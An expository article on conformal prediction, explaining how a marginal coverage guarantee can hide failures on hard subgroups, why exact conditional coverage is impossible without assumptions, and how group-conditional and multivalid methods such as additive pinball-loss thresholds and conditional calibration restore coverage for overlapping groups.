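# Group-conditional and multivalid coverage: when a long-run average guarantee hides failures on hard cases

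## How can a long-run coverage guarantee hold while hard cases fail?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that attaches a set of possible answers to each of a model's predictions. A hospital model that forecasts a stay of six days might also give an interval of three to nine days, and an image classifier might return both "wolf" and "husky" instead of just one. The user picks an allowed miss rate α, and the method sizes the sets to match, so with the common choice of α = 0.1, about 90% of them contain the truth. This works with any model, because the sets are larger when the model is poor. But the 90% is an average over all cases. A method can reach it even if its sets miss the truth for nearly every member of some small group, and the average doesn't show whether the misses are concentrated in that group or spread evenly.

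### Scores, thresholds and prediction sets

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) builds prediction sets from a nonconformity score, a number s(x, y) that measures how badly a candidate label y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For a numerical forecast f(x), the usual score is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. For a classifier, it can be the negative of the model's estimated probability of the label, so that unlikely labels score high. The prediction set contains every label that scores at or below a threshold, so for a given score function, the threshold determines the set. The set covers when it contains the true label, which happens exactly when the true label's score is at or below the threshold.

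The standard version, split conformal prediction, takes that number from past cases not used to train the model. Suppose a model forecasts delivery times, and its errors on nine such deliveries, which serve as the scores, were 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 25 minutes. For a coverage target of 1−α and n past scores, the method picks the score in position (1−α)(n+1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With a target of 80% and nine scores, that is the eighth score, 12 minutes. If the model now forecasts 40 minutes, the prediction set runs from 28 to 52 minutes.

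The new delivery's error is still unknown, but if it is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old errors, it has an eight in ten chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is at most 12 minutes. This is true however good or bad the model is. The method therefore has marginal coverage, which means that the prediction set contains the true value with probability at least 1−α, averaged over everything that is uncertain, including which input arrives.

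### Exchangeable data and arbitrary sequences

The ranking argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool, but real streams of cases often are not. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical triage, where a flu season or a large transport accident changes which patients arrive. In the worst case, each score is higher than all the scores before it, and a threshold taken from past scores misses every time.

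An arbitrary sequence has no population, and hence no probability to average over, so coverage is measured as the share of the T rounds so far in which the set covered the outcome. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares the two settings: with exchangeable data one can ask for a coverage probability near 1−α at each round, but without exchangeability one can ask only for a running average that approaches 1−α. The literature calls the second setting adversarial because the guarantee must hold even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the method's past behaviour. "Marginal coverage" refers to the average in both settings.

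### The pinball loss

A method for arbitrary sequences has to move its threshold as it goes, and it needs a rule for which way and how far. The pinball loss supplies one. For a threshold τ and a true label with score s, the loss is

- (1−α)(s − τ) if s > τ, which is a miss;
- α(τ − s) if s ≤ τ, which is a hit.

At a 90% target, a threshold one unit too low costs 0.9 and a threshold one unit too high costs 0.1. Now consider how the loss changes as τ rises. After a miss the slope is −(1−α), and after a hit it is α. Writing 1{s ≤ τ} for the coverage indicator, which is 1 on a hit and 0 on a miss, a single formula gives both values:

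slope = 1{s ≤ τ} − (1−α).

(At s = τ the loss has a kink, and the convention is to use the slope for a hit.) Averaged over many cases, the slope equals the observed coverage minus the target, so a threshold that makes the average slope zero has exactly the right coverage. It also minimises the average loss, because the loss is convex. The minimiser of the expected pinball loss is therefore a quantile, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) recall in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. Here, it is the value that a share 1−α of the scores do not exceed.

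The same slope gives an online rule that moves the threshold against the slope after each round, with a small step size η. The threshold rises by η(1−α) after a miss and falls by ηα after a hit. At a 90% target, one miss raises the threshold as much as nine hits lower it.

### Adaptive Conformal Inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into the method now known as ACI. Their version adjusts a working miss level α_t and derives the threshold from it: at round t the threshold is the (1−α_t)-quantile of past scores. Let err_t be 1 if the set misses and 0 if it covers. The update is

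α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

with a step size γ > 0. A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it a little, which narrows the next set.

The proof that this works on every sequence takes a few lines. Add up the updates from round 1 to round T. Each intermediate α_t appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).

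The left side cannot grow without limit. Once α_t falls below 0, the method returns every possible label, which cannot miss, so the next update pushes α_t back up. Once α_t rises above 1, the method returns the empty set, which must miss, and the next update pushes α_t down. A single step is shorter than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Dividing both sides by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1−α_1} + γ) / (γT).

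The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(γT), with no assumption about the data. With Gibbs and Candès's values, α_1 = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is under two percentage points after 10,000 rounds but too loose to rule out any error rate in the first 200. If one moves the threshold directly with step size η, and the scores lie between 0 and B, the same argument gives a bound of (B + η)/(ηT).

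Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of daily stock volatility and tracked coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. A version with a fixed miss level failed badly on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would have if each forecast had independently had a 10% chance of missing. They showed four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but ACI performed well on all twelve.

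The proof doesn't use the input. It uses only the record of hits and misses, plus the fact that a full set must cover and an empty set must miss. The score can depend on the input, so the sets may well differ from one case to the next, but the correction after a hit or a miss is the same for every case. Ramalingam and colleagues note that ACI chooses its threshold independently of the current input. The theorem therefore limits how many misses occur but not where they fall. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that returning all labels on 90% of rounds and none on the rest would meet a 90% target.

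Misses can also bunch up in time. With a constant step, ACI's threshold never settles, even when the data are independent draws from one population. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the probability of covering the next label then swings towards 0 and towards 1 infinitely often. Gui and colleagues show that the guarantee makes some of this instability unavoidable. Even a perfectly calibrated method would have lucky and unlucky stretches, and its count of misses would drift from αT by an amount of order √T. A rule that must keep the count closer than that on every sequence has to correct for luck, so it repeatedly departs from perfect calibration. Looser constraints, which let the count drift by √T or more, do not worsen the rate of error in this way. Steps that shrink at a suitable pace let the threshold converge, provided the data are independent draws and the score function itself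 settles down. But the limit is a single threshold for every input, with the right coverage on average.

### How much a group can lose

Suppose marginal coverage is exactly 1−α, and take a group that makes up a share p of the cases. Let c be the coverage inside the group and c′ the coverage outside it. Then

1 − α = p·c + (1 − p)·c′.

Coverage outside the group cannot exceed 1, so p·c is at least (1 − α) − (1 − p), which is p − α. Dividing by p, and remembering that coverage cannot be negative,

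c ≥ max(0, 1 − α/p).

Nothing in the marginal guarantee rules out this floor. For a 90% target it works out as follows.

| Group's share of cases | Lowest possible coverage in the group | Coverage of all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% |

A method that is right 90% of the time can be wrong for everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, or for half of a group that makes up a fifth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predicted ranges are correct for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Since the ranges are wrong for only 5% of patients, the under-25s can be at most 5% of the total, which is easy to imagine in many clinics.

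One way to protect groups is to raise the overall coverage target. By the same inequality, a group's miss rate is at most the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of the population. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the overall target would have to be 99.5%. Barber and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory because it makes the intervals extremely wide for everyone.

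ACI can reach this floor on a simple sequence, even though it reacts to its own misses. Suppose every tenth patient belongs to a group whose true labels always score 0.9, while everyone else's score 0.3 or less. The version of ACI that moves the threshold directly starts at 0.5 with a step of 0.05. Nine hits in a row lower the threshold to 0.455. The tenth patient's set misses, which raises the threshold back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Overall coverage is 90%, exactly on target, but the group's coverage is zero. The method raises the threshold after each miss, but the increase applies to the next nine patients, who would have been covered without it.

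### Why misses gather in the hard cases

Misses can pile up in any group, easy or hard, without changing the overall average. In practice they tend to pile up where prediction is difficult, because the same threshold is applied to inputs with unequal noise. With the plain error |y − f(x)| as the score, every interval has the same width. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in 80% of cases and 3 in the other 20%. A threshold of about 2.37 then gives 90% coverage overall, but 98% on the easy cases and 57% on the hard ones, which is not much above the 50% they would get if every miss fell on them. Separate thresholds of about 1.6 and 4.9 would have given each group 90%.

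Bastani and colleagues deliberately produced this effect by simulating data with ten yes/no features, one of which added much more noise to the label than the other nine. Split conformal prediction gave everyone intervals of the same width, so it over-covered people without the noisy feature and under-covered people with it. It also over-covered some groups and under-covered others when predicting income from California census records, where the groups were two sexes and five racial categories.

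The same researchers tested ACI on twenty years of AMD share prices. They numbered the trading days and defined twenty groups, one for the days divisible by each number from 1 to 20. They then added noise to each day's returns for every group the day belonged to. Over all days, which make up the first group, ACI came very close to its 90% target, but it fell short on most of the other groups, in some by 10 to 20 percentage points. Bharti and colleagues report group coverage of 70% or less for a more recent marginal method, on synthetic data that they built so that such methods would do poorly. Because the researchers made these groups hard on purpose, the experiments show that the failure can happen and how large it can be, but not how common it is.

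*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) audits split conformal prediction at a 90% target. The method met the target overall, but coverage was above 99% for people aged 18 to 39 and about 82% for those aged 60 and over. It was about 94% for women and 86% for men. The oldest group, which has the highest cardiovascular risk, had a miss rate more than twenty times that of the youngest. The same pattern appeared with three quite different prediction models.

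*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) documents a similar cancellation in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where excess coverage of the well-predicted majority offsets the shortfall among patients who are hard to predict. Readers can infer almost nothing from the overall rate about coverage in the small high-risk groups that a clinician worries about most. The paper concludes that they can infer nothing about any single subgroup, which is slightly too strong, because a group that makes up half the patients must have at least 80% coverage when the overall rate is 90%.

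A better score can remove part of the problem. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that input makes the intervals wider where the estimated noise is greater. If the scores then have much the same distribution in every group, a single threshold will cover the groups about equally, as Angelopoulos and colleagues observe. How well this works depends on the noise estimate, which is likely to be worst for rare and unusual cases, where there is little data to learn from. The marginal guarantee holds whether the estimate is good or bad, so meeting the target is not evidence that the estimate is good. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the target level at every input and still return informative sets.

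## Why can no method guarantee coverage for every possible input?

A guarantee that held at every input would leave no room for hidden failures. This is exact conditional coverage. For a new case with input X and true label Y, it requires of the prediction set C(X) that

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Marginal coverage averages over the inputs that might arrive. Here the input is fixed at x, and only the label and the past data the method used are random. "Almost every" allows exceptions only on a set of inputs with total probability zero. With this guarantee, a patient could read a 90% range as a statement about people with exactly the same age, weight and blood pressure. Every group would also have at least 90% coverage, because a group's coverage is an average over its members' inputs.

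Split conformal prediction's marginal coverage guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever population the cases come from. No method can give a distribution-free guarantee of conditional coverage unless its prediction sets are useless.

### Infinite sets

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this for continuous features, meaning no single value has positive probability. Suppose a method has conditional coverage at level 1−α for every population. If the labels are numerical, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α at almost every input, so the expected length is infinite. For classification, Vovk showed that each label, however implausible, belongs to the set with probability at least 1−α. With 1,000 possible labels and α = 0.1,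 the set contains at least 900 labels on average.

A method can reach this level without looking at any data by returning every possible label with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the theorem as a proof that no method improves on this random choice. The theorem's conclusion applies to every population with continuous features, so a method that protects against strange populations has to return useless sets on well-behaved ones too.

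### What a finite sample cannot rule out

Let P be the real population, x any input and y any label, however absurd. For example, x could be a two-kilometre delivery and y a delivery time of one year. For the proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a second population P′ that matches P except that a tiny share ε of its cases are exact copies of (x, y). In P′ the input x has positive probability, and its label is always y. The guarantee applies to P′ too, so a method that learns from P′ must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1−α.

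But a sample of n cases from P′ contains one of the planted copies with probability at most nε. Without a copy, nothing distinguishes it from a sample from P, so the method must behave in nearly the same way on both:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε when the data come from P.

With 1,000 past cases and one planted case per million, the last term is 0.001. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the term vanishes in the limit, and the argument works for every y.

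If every label is probably in the set, then the set is probably infinite in length. When each label is missing with probability at most α, the set misses on average at most αL of any interval of length L. A set of total length a or less misses at least L − a of that interval. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, shows that the set is this short with probability at most αL/(L − a). As L grows, the bound falls to α. This holds for every a, so the set has finite length with probability at most α.

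Lei and Wasserman replace the real labels throughout a neighbourhood of x, rather than at a single point, with labels spread evenly over an enormous range. They choose a neighbourhood so small that the sample probably contains no case from it. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the impossibility from classical theory. They treat a prediction set as the labels that a statistical test does not reject, so known limits on tests become limits on prediction sets.

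### Coverage in every large subset

Protecting groups of a reasonable size may be enough. Barber and colleagues examine a weaker target, which requires coverage of at least 1−α within every subset of inputs that has probability at least δ. At δ = 0.1, any group making up at least a tenth of the population would have coverage of at least 1−α, however the group was chosen.

The trivial way to guarantee 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population is to raise the overall target to 1 − αδ. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. For α = δ = 0.1, that means running split conformal prediction at 99%.

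The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that one cannot do essentially better. Let L_P(1−t) be the smallest possible expected length of sets with marginal coverage 1−t under the population P, for someone who knows P completely. If the features are continuous, any method that achieves the relaxed target for all populations has an expected length of at least

the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] · L_P(1 − cαδ).

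The number c indexes a family of trivial methods. Each builds a set with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, returns that set with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and otherwise returns the empty set. Setting c = 1 gives the plain 99% method, and c = 0 gives the coin flip between all labels and none.

Suppose labels equal a function of the input plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation 1. Someone who knew the function and the noise distribution could achieve 90% coverage at every input with intervals of length 3.29. For α = δ = 0.1, the minimum in the theorem occurs at c = 1 and gives a lower bound of 5.15, the length of a 99% interval. The distribution-free guarantee therefore requires intervals at least 57% longer, even when all inputs are equally easy. If the noise has exponential tails instead, so that large errors are more common, the intervals must be twice as long as they would need to be if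 the distribution were known.

The word "essentially" is needed because the theorem compares methods with what someone who knows the population could achieve. If its model is poor, split conformal prediction at 99% can produce intervals longer than L_P(0.99), and the theorem does not rule out improving on it in that case. With a good enough model and a suitable score, its intervals have nearly the same length as L_P(0.99).

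Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof that explains why protecting even large subsets requires such large prediction sets. They draw a long list of M cases from P and treat the list as the population. Because the features are continuous, each input on the list occurs once, with one label. Let B be any set of input–label pairs that makes up at least a share δ of the list, such as the pairs with unusually large errors. The inputs in B form a subset to which the guarantee applies, so the method must cover at least 1−α of the pairs in B. If M is much larger than n², a sample of n cases from the list is almost indistinguishable from a sample from P, because it will rarely contain the same case twice. The method must therefore cover at least 1−α of the cases in every such B under P too, including a B made up of rare labels.

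Suppose the prediction sets are fixed in advance, and let m be the overall miss rate. If m is at least δ, some group B with share δ contains only misses, so its coverage is zero. If m is smaller, let B contain all the misses plus enough other cases to reach a share of δ. Coverage within B is then 1 − m/δ, which is at least 1 − α only if m ≤ αδ. The general bound includes c because it allows for randomness in the data and the method.

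A different relaxation would allow a miss rate above α at some inputs, as long as those inputs have total probability at most δ. This target is no easier to meet. Any method that meets the subset target also meets this one, because otherwise the inputs with miss rates above α would form a protected subset with too many misses. The converse also holds after adjusting α and δ, so Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the two targets as essentially equivalent.

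### Restricting the family of subsets

The proof relies on a subset containing exactly the inputs whose labels turned out badly. Few people would want protection for such an arbitrary subset. A patient cares about similar patients, and a regulator cares about groups that someone can describe. If the guarantee covers only a restricted family of subsets, that family may not include one that isolates the bad cases.

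The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how finely a family of sets can pick out cases. A family shatters a collection of points if, for every subset of them, it has a set that contains those points and none of the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection that the family shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they shatter any two distinct points but never three, since no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. In d dimensions, balls and half-spaces (all points on one side of a flat boundary) both have VC dimension d + 1. A list of 1,000 groups has VC dimension at most 9, since shattering ten points takes 1,024 sets. The family of all subsets shatters collections of any size.

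Barber and colleagues prove results in both directions. If the family shatters almost every collection of 2n + 2 points, where n is the number of past cases, the lower bound for all subsets returns unchanged. Balls and half-spaces reach this point once there are at least 2n + 1 features. (This version of the theorem asks for coverage on all exchangeable data. If the guarantee only has to hold for independent draws, the researchers can prove it only for a VC dimension much larger than n².)

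For families of sets with low VC dimension, one method gives both coverage and reasonably short intervals. It computes a threshold from the past scores in each sufficiently common set that contains the new input, and uses the largest of these thresholds. Coverage holds for any family and any sample size, but whether the intervals are reasonably short depends on the VC dimension, V. If V is small compared with δn/log²n, where n now counts the cases held out for setting thresholds, the intervals are close to those the same rule would give with full knowledge of the population. The remaining error corresponds to a change in α of order √(V log²n/(δn)).

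That last result needs a lot of data. For balls in ten dimensions with δ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.97 with 10,000 held-out cases and about 0.14 with a million, and the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified constant. The largest threshold may also be impossible to compute efficiently when the family is infinite. Using a finite list of groups avoids searching infinitely many sets, and more efficient methods exist for that case.

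### Features that repeat

Both impossibility theorems assume continuous features. If the input takes only a few values, a method can avoid the problem by computing a separate threshold for each value, using only past cases with that value. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives exact conditional coverage, assuming only that the data are exchangeable. Vovk makes the same exception for any individual input value with positive probability.

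Exact coverage is useful only if the values recur often enough. At a 90% target, the method needs nine past cases with a given value before the threshold is finite. Twenty yes/no features have 1,048,576 combinations, so even if the cases were spread evenly, the method would need about 9.4 million past cases to have a finite threshold for every combination. Real data are less even, so finite thresholds for the rare combinations would take many more cases.

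Recording everything in whole numbers does not avoid the theorem either. The proof works whenever the planted point's probability is tiny compared with 1/n, which is just as possible when input values almost never repeat. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite an extension of the impossibility result to such nearly continuous features. If some values have positive probability but the rest of the distribution is continuous, a method with exact conditional coverage must still sometimes return infinite sets.

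### What assumptions buy

The planted-point argument also requires the guarantee to hold for every population, including ones where the labels change abruptly at x. Excluding such populations can make a stronger guarantee possible.

Under the strongest assumptions, exact coverage at every input is possible with a finite sample. In ordinary linear regression, the label is assumed to be a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. The error of a new prediction, divided by its estimated standard error, then has the same known distribution whatever the features are. The textbook prediction interval therefore has finite length and coverage of exactly 1−α at every x, as Tibshirani and colleagues show.

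This holds only if the model is right. Lei and Wasserman used the textbook interval to predict fuel consumption from horsepower for about 400 cars. Overall coverage was reasonably close to the 90% target, but the noise was uneven, so the band was too wide for weak engines and too narrow for powerful ones. Conditional coverage failed because the model's assumption about the noise was false, and the overall rate did not show this.

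A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that the distribution of labels changes only gradually with the input. Lei and Wasserman divide the feature space into small bins and calibrate each bin separately, which guarantees coverage on average within every bin for any population. If the population is also smooth, a bin's average coverage is close to the coverage at each point in it. The largest shortfall in coverage at any input then tends to zero if the bins shrink as the data grow and, among other conditions, the density of the features is bounded away from zero and infinity.

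The sets converge slowly to the ideal ones when there are many features. In the simplest case of their theorem, the difference is of order (log n/n)^{1/(d+3)}, where d is the number of features. Ignoring the logarithm, halving that error takes 16 times as much data with one feature and 8,192 times as much with ten. They also prove that no method can converge faster under the same assumptions, and they call their bands unsuitable for high-dimensional problems.

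*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) reaches a similar position. It gives a method that weights past cases by their closeness to the new one. At a fixed context, the method's coverage error is of order (log n/n)^{s/(2s+d)}, where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With s = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. The paper keeps marginal calibration as its main approach because it works in finite samples, for any distribution and with many features.

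No sample can confirm the smoothness assumption either, because a population with an abrupt change in some tiny region produces almost the same data as a smooth one. The user needs another reason to assume smoothness, such as knowledge of the physical process.

### Limiting the size of the miss rate

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a target between marginal and conditional coverage that needs no assumption of smoothness. They treat the miss rate as a function of the input, α(x), and limit its overall size instead of its value at each point. In its basic form, L^k-coverage control requires

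(E[α(X)^k])^{1/k} ≤ α.

When k = 1, the left side is the average miss rate, so the condition is marginal coverage. As k grows, inputs with high miss rates count for more, and in the limit the condition becomes exact conditional coverage. For any k, inputs with a miss rate of ε or more have total probability at most (α/ε)^k. With a 90% target, the share of inputs with coverage of 80% or less is at most a half for k = 1, a quarter for k = 2 and an eighth for k = 3. A group that the method always misses can make up at most 10% of the population under marginal coverage and at most 1% for k = 2.

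With continuous features, this form of guarantee is hard to achieve even for k = 2. The square of α(x) is the probability that two independent labels at the same input would both fall outside the set, but the data contain only one label per input. Lee and Ren therefore control weighted averages of α(x) instead, for example with bell-shaped weights centred on a randomly chosen point. Their method for k = 2 draws many centres and assigns two past cases to each. It then finds the smallest threshold at which the weighted share of pairs with both labels outside their sets, plus a small correction, is at most α². The resulting bound applies to weights that the method scales using separate data, and it holds for finite samples from any population.

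Weights are a general way to describe relaxations of conditional coverage. Exact conditional coverage is equivalent to a weighted miss rate of at most α for every nonnegative weight function. Coverage on a subset corresponds to a weight of 1 inside the subset and 0 outside. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes weighted coverage conditions as a partial way around the impossibility result. Lee and Ren's target remains achievable because it requires small weighted miss rates only for most of the randomly drawn weight functions.

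The protection is only approximate and local. If a small group's members are scattered among other people, the averages can hide that group's low coverage. The method still uses one threshold for every input, so it protects the hard cases by enlarging everyone's sets.

In one of Lee and Ren's simulations, a single feature runs from 0 to 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 up to 8 and 5 above it, and the target coverage is 80%. With a perfect model of the average label, a threshold of about 1.8 on the size of the error would give marginal coverage but miss 72% of cases in the noisy fifth. The unsmoothed condition for k = 2 would raise the threshold to 3.8, which would still miss 45% there, more than twice the allowed rate. The simulation itself used a cruder model, and the k = 2 method lowered the miss rates for most inputs by making the sets wider. When Lee and Ren used a score that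 already adapted to the noise, the method's sets were much like those of split conformal prediction.

They also tested the method with ten features and found that it controlled the weighted rates tightly and the unweighted ones approximately. However, each feature ranged from 0 to 5 and the weighting curves had widths of 5, 10 and 15, so every average included a large part of the feature space. Narrower weights would give more information about individual inputs but leave fewer cases near each centre. Larger values of k also need far more data to give sets of practical width, and Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most uses.

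### Sequences in which nothing repeats

In an arbitrary sequence, coverage at an input, or context, x can only mean the share of rounds with that context in which the set contained the true label. If each context occurs only once, this share is either 0 or 1, so a method must cover on every round to reach 90% at every context. An opponent who can predict the method's sets can prevent this by choosing a missing label whenever a set doesn't include them all. A method could give each round a 90% chance of coverage by randomly returning all labels nine times in ten and none otherwise, but this is the same useless coin flip as before.

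The relaxed target still fails, even though its guarantee applies only to sets of contexts that account for at least δT of the T rounds. Suppose no context repeats. One such set contains every context on which the method missed, plus others if needed to reach the required size. By the same arithmetic as before, the method can miss at most αδT times, so for α = δ = 0.1 its overall coverage must be at least 99%.

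Unlike an input that appears only once, a group that recurs can have coverage close to the target, even if no two of its members are identical. After five rounds its coverage can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, and after a hundred it can be within a percentage point of any target. If the groups don't overlap, running a separate copy of ACI for each one gives each group the earlier bound, with its own number of rounds T_G in place of T. Each group then needs many rounds of its own before the bound is informative, and a rare group takes many more rounds overall to reach that point.

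## How can coverage be guaranteed for many overlapping groups at once?

A method can guarantee coverage for every group on a finite list and still return prediction sets of a useful size. Suppose the past cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the method computes its thresholds once, from a fixed collection of past cases called the calibration set. If no case belongs to more than one group, it is enough to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, using only that group's calibration scores. The ranking argument holds within each group as it does in the whole population, so with n_G calibration cases in group G, coverage there is at least 1−α, and at most 1−α + 1/(n_G + 1) if no two scores are equal. Vovk and others developed this method under the name Mondrian conformal prediction. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, credit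 Yaniv Romano and others with proposing it for demographic groups where fairness is a concern.

The method fails when groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both the women and the over-60s, which usually have different thresholds. If she and all other women over 60 get the women's threshold, the over-60s lose their guarantee, because many of them no longer get that group's threshold.

One approach is to split the population into cells that don't overlap, such as women over 60 and men under 60, and calibrate each cell separately. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, point out that this can break a group into many small cells. They quote a bound on how much an unlucky calibration set can raise the miss rate. With 1,000 past cases, the miss rate exceeds α by at most 3.9 percentage points in 95% of draws. With 20 past cases, the bound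 is 27 points. If a group of 1,000 is split into 50 equal cells, each cell has only the 27-point bound.

### Taking the largest threshold

Barber and colleagues give each new case the largest threshold among its groups, which avoids splitting overlapping groups into disjoint cells. Every member of a group G gets at least G's own threshold, so coverage in G is at least what calibrating G separately would have given, however the groups overlap.

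The drawback is that coverage can only go up. If many members of an easy group also belong to a hard one, those members get the hard group's threshold, while the rest keep a threshold that was already high enough for the easy group as a whole. The easy group then gets more coverage than the user asked for, and larger sets.

### Adding up group parameters

Jung and colleagues use a sum instead of a maximum. Each group G gets one number λ_G, which may be negative, and the threshold for an input x is

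f(x) = f₀(x) + the sum of λ_G over all groups G that contain x.

Here f₀ is any starting threshold, such as zero or the single threshold from split conformal prediction. The method chooses all the λ_G together to minimise the average pinball loss. This is a convex problem with one unknown per group, and standard software solves it quickly.

To see why this gives group-conditional coverage, raise one parameter λ_G slightly and leave the others alone. The threshold rises by the same amount for every case in G and doesn't change for anyone else. For each case in G, the pinball loss has slope 1{s ≤ f(x)} − (1−α), the coverage indicator minus the target. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

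E[1{X in G} · (1{s ≤ f(X)} − (1−α))] = P(X in G) · (coverage in G − (1−α)).

At the minimum this rate must be zero, because otherwise a small change in λ_G would reduce the loss. So coverage in G is exactly 1−α. Each group has its own parameter and so its own equation, and all the equations hold at the same minimum. The argument assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution, which the user can ensure by adding a little random noise to them.

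The result covers only the groups on the list. It does not cover their intersections, which would need parameters of their own.

### An example with two overlapping groups

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model forecasts delivery times, and the user wants 90% coverage across all deliveries, and also within rush-hour deliveries and within rural deliveries. The score is the size of the error in minutes. There are four kinds of delivery, depending on whether a delivery is at rush hour and whether it is rural. Within each kind, errors are spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

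| Deliveries | Share | Maximum error | Threshold, largest rule | Coverage, largest rule | Threshold, additive rule | Coverage, additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 10 | 13.9 | 100% | 9.1 | 90.8% |
| Rush hour only | 40% | 14 | 14.0 | 100% | 12.5 | 89.3% |
| Rural only | 10% | 26 | 24.3 | 93.3% | 22.6 | 87.0% |
| Both | 10% | 28 | 24.3 | 86.7% | 26.0 | 93.0% |
| **All deliveries** | 100% | | | 98.0% | | 90.0% |
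| **All rush hour** | 50% | | | 97.3% | | 90.0% |
| **All rural** | 20% | | | 90.0% | | 90.0% |

Calibrating each group separately gives thresholds of 13.9 minutes for all deliveries, 14.0 for rush-hour deliveries and 24.3 for rural ones. The largest-threshold rule applies 24.3 to every rural delivery, including those at rush hour, which raises the rush-hour group's coverage to 97.3%. The additive rule starts from 9.1 minutes for every delivery and adds 3.4 at rush hour and 13.5 in rural areas, so rural rush-hour deliveries get 26.0. All three groups then have exactly 90% coverage, and the average interval is 27 minutes long, compared with 32 under the largest-threshold rule.

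The largest-threshold rule does worse on the hardest deliveries, even though its sets are larger on average, because its rural threshold is a compromise between rural deliveries at rush hour and easier ones at other times. The additive rule isn't exact for these subgroups either. It covers 93% of rural deliveries at rush hour and 87% of those at other times, and the two errors cancel within the rural group.

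Jung and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated data in which ten yes/no features defined 20 overlapping groups, and some features added much more noise than others. With 15,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the additive rule's coverage was very close to 90% in all 20 groups. The largest-threshold rule overcovered almost all of them, especially those with little noise. They also tested the rules on predicting incomes from US census records, with five racial groups and two sexes. In the California data, the additive rule's coverage was almost exactly on target, while the largest-threshold rule clearly overcovered two of the groups and generally gave much larger sets.

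### Including the new case in the fit

The simulation had 750 calibration cases for each parameter. With far fewer, the additive rule covers new cases less often than it should, because it fits its thresholds to the calibration scores but not to the new one. Even with a single threshold, given ten calibration scores and a 90% target, minimising the pinball loss can return the ninth smallest score. This covers nine of the ten calibration cases, but a new case's score falls at or below it with probability only 9/11, or 82%. Split conformal prediction uses the tenth smallest score instead, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

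*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this correction to many parameters. For each candidate label y, its method, conditional calibration, computes the score the new case would have if y were the true label, adds that score to the calibration data, and fits the additive threshold to all n + 1 cases. The prediction set includes y if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the new input. With a single group containing everyone, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

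When y is the true label, the fit uses n + 1 exchangeable cases and treats them all alike. Setting the derivative for G to zero now says that, among those n + 1 cases, the members of G have coverage 1−α. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so it inherits the same coverage on average. One complication is that the fitted threshold passes exactly through some of the scores, where the pinball loss has its kink. These cases count as covered, which can push coverage slightly above the target. If there are K groups and the scores are continuous, the final result is

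1−α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1−α + K / ((n+1) · P(X in G)).

The lower bound holds for any distribution. With 20 groups and 10,000 past cases, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has coverage between 90% and 92%. With 1,000 past cases, the upper bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit coverage. A randomised version, which uses a random draw to decide which borderline labels to include, gives coverage of exactly 1−α.

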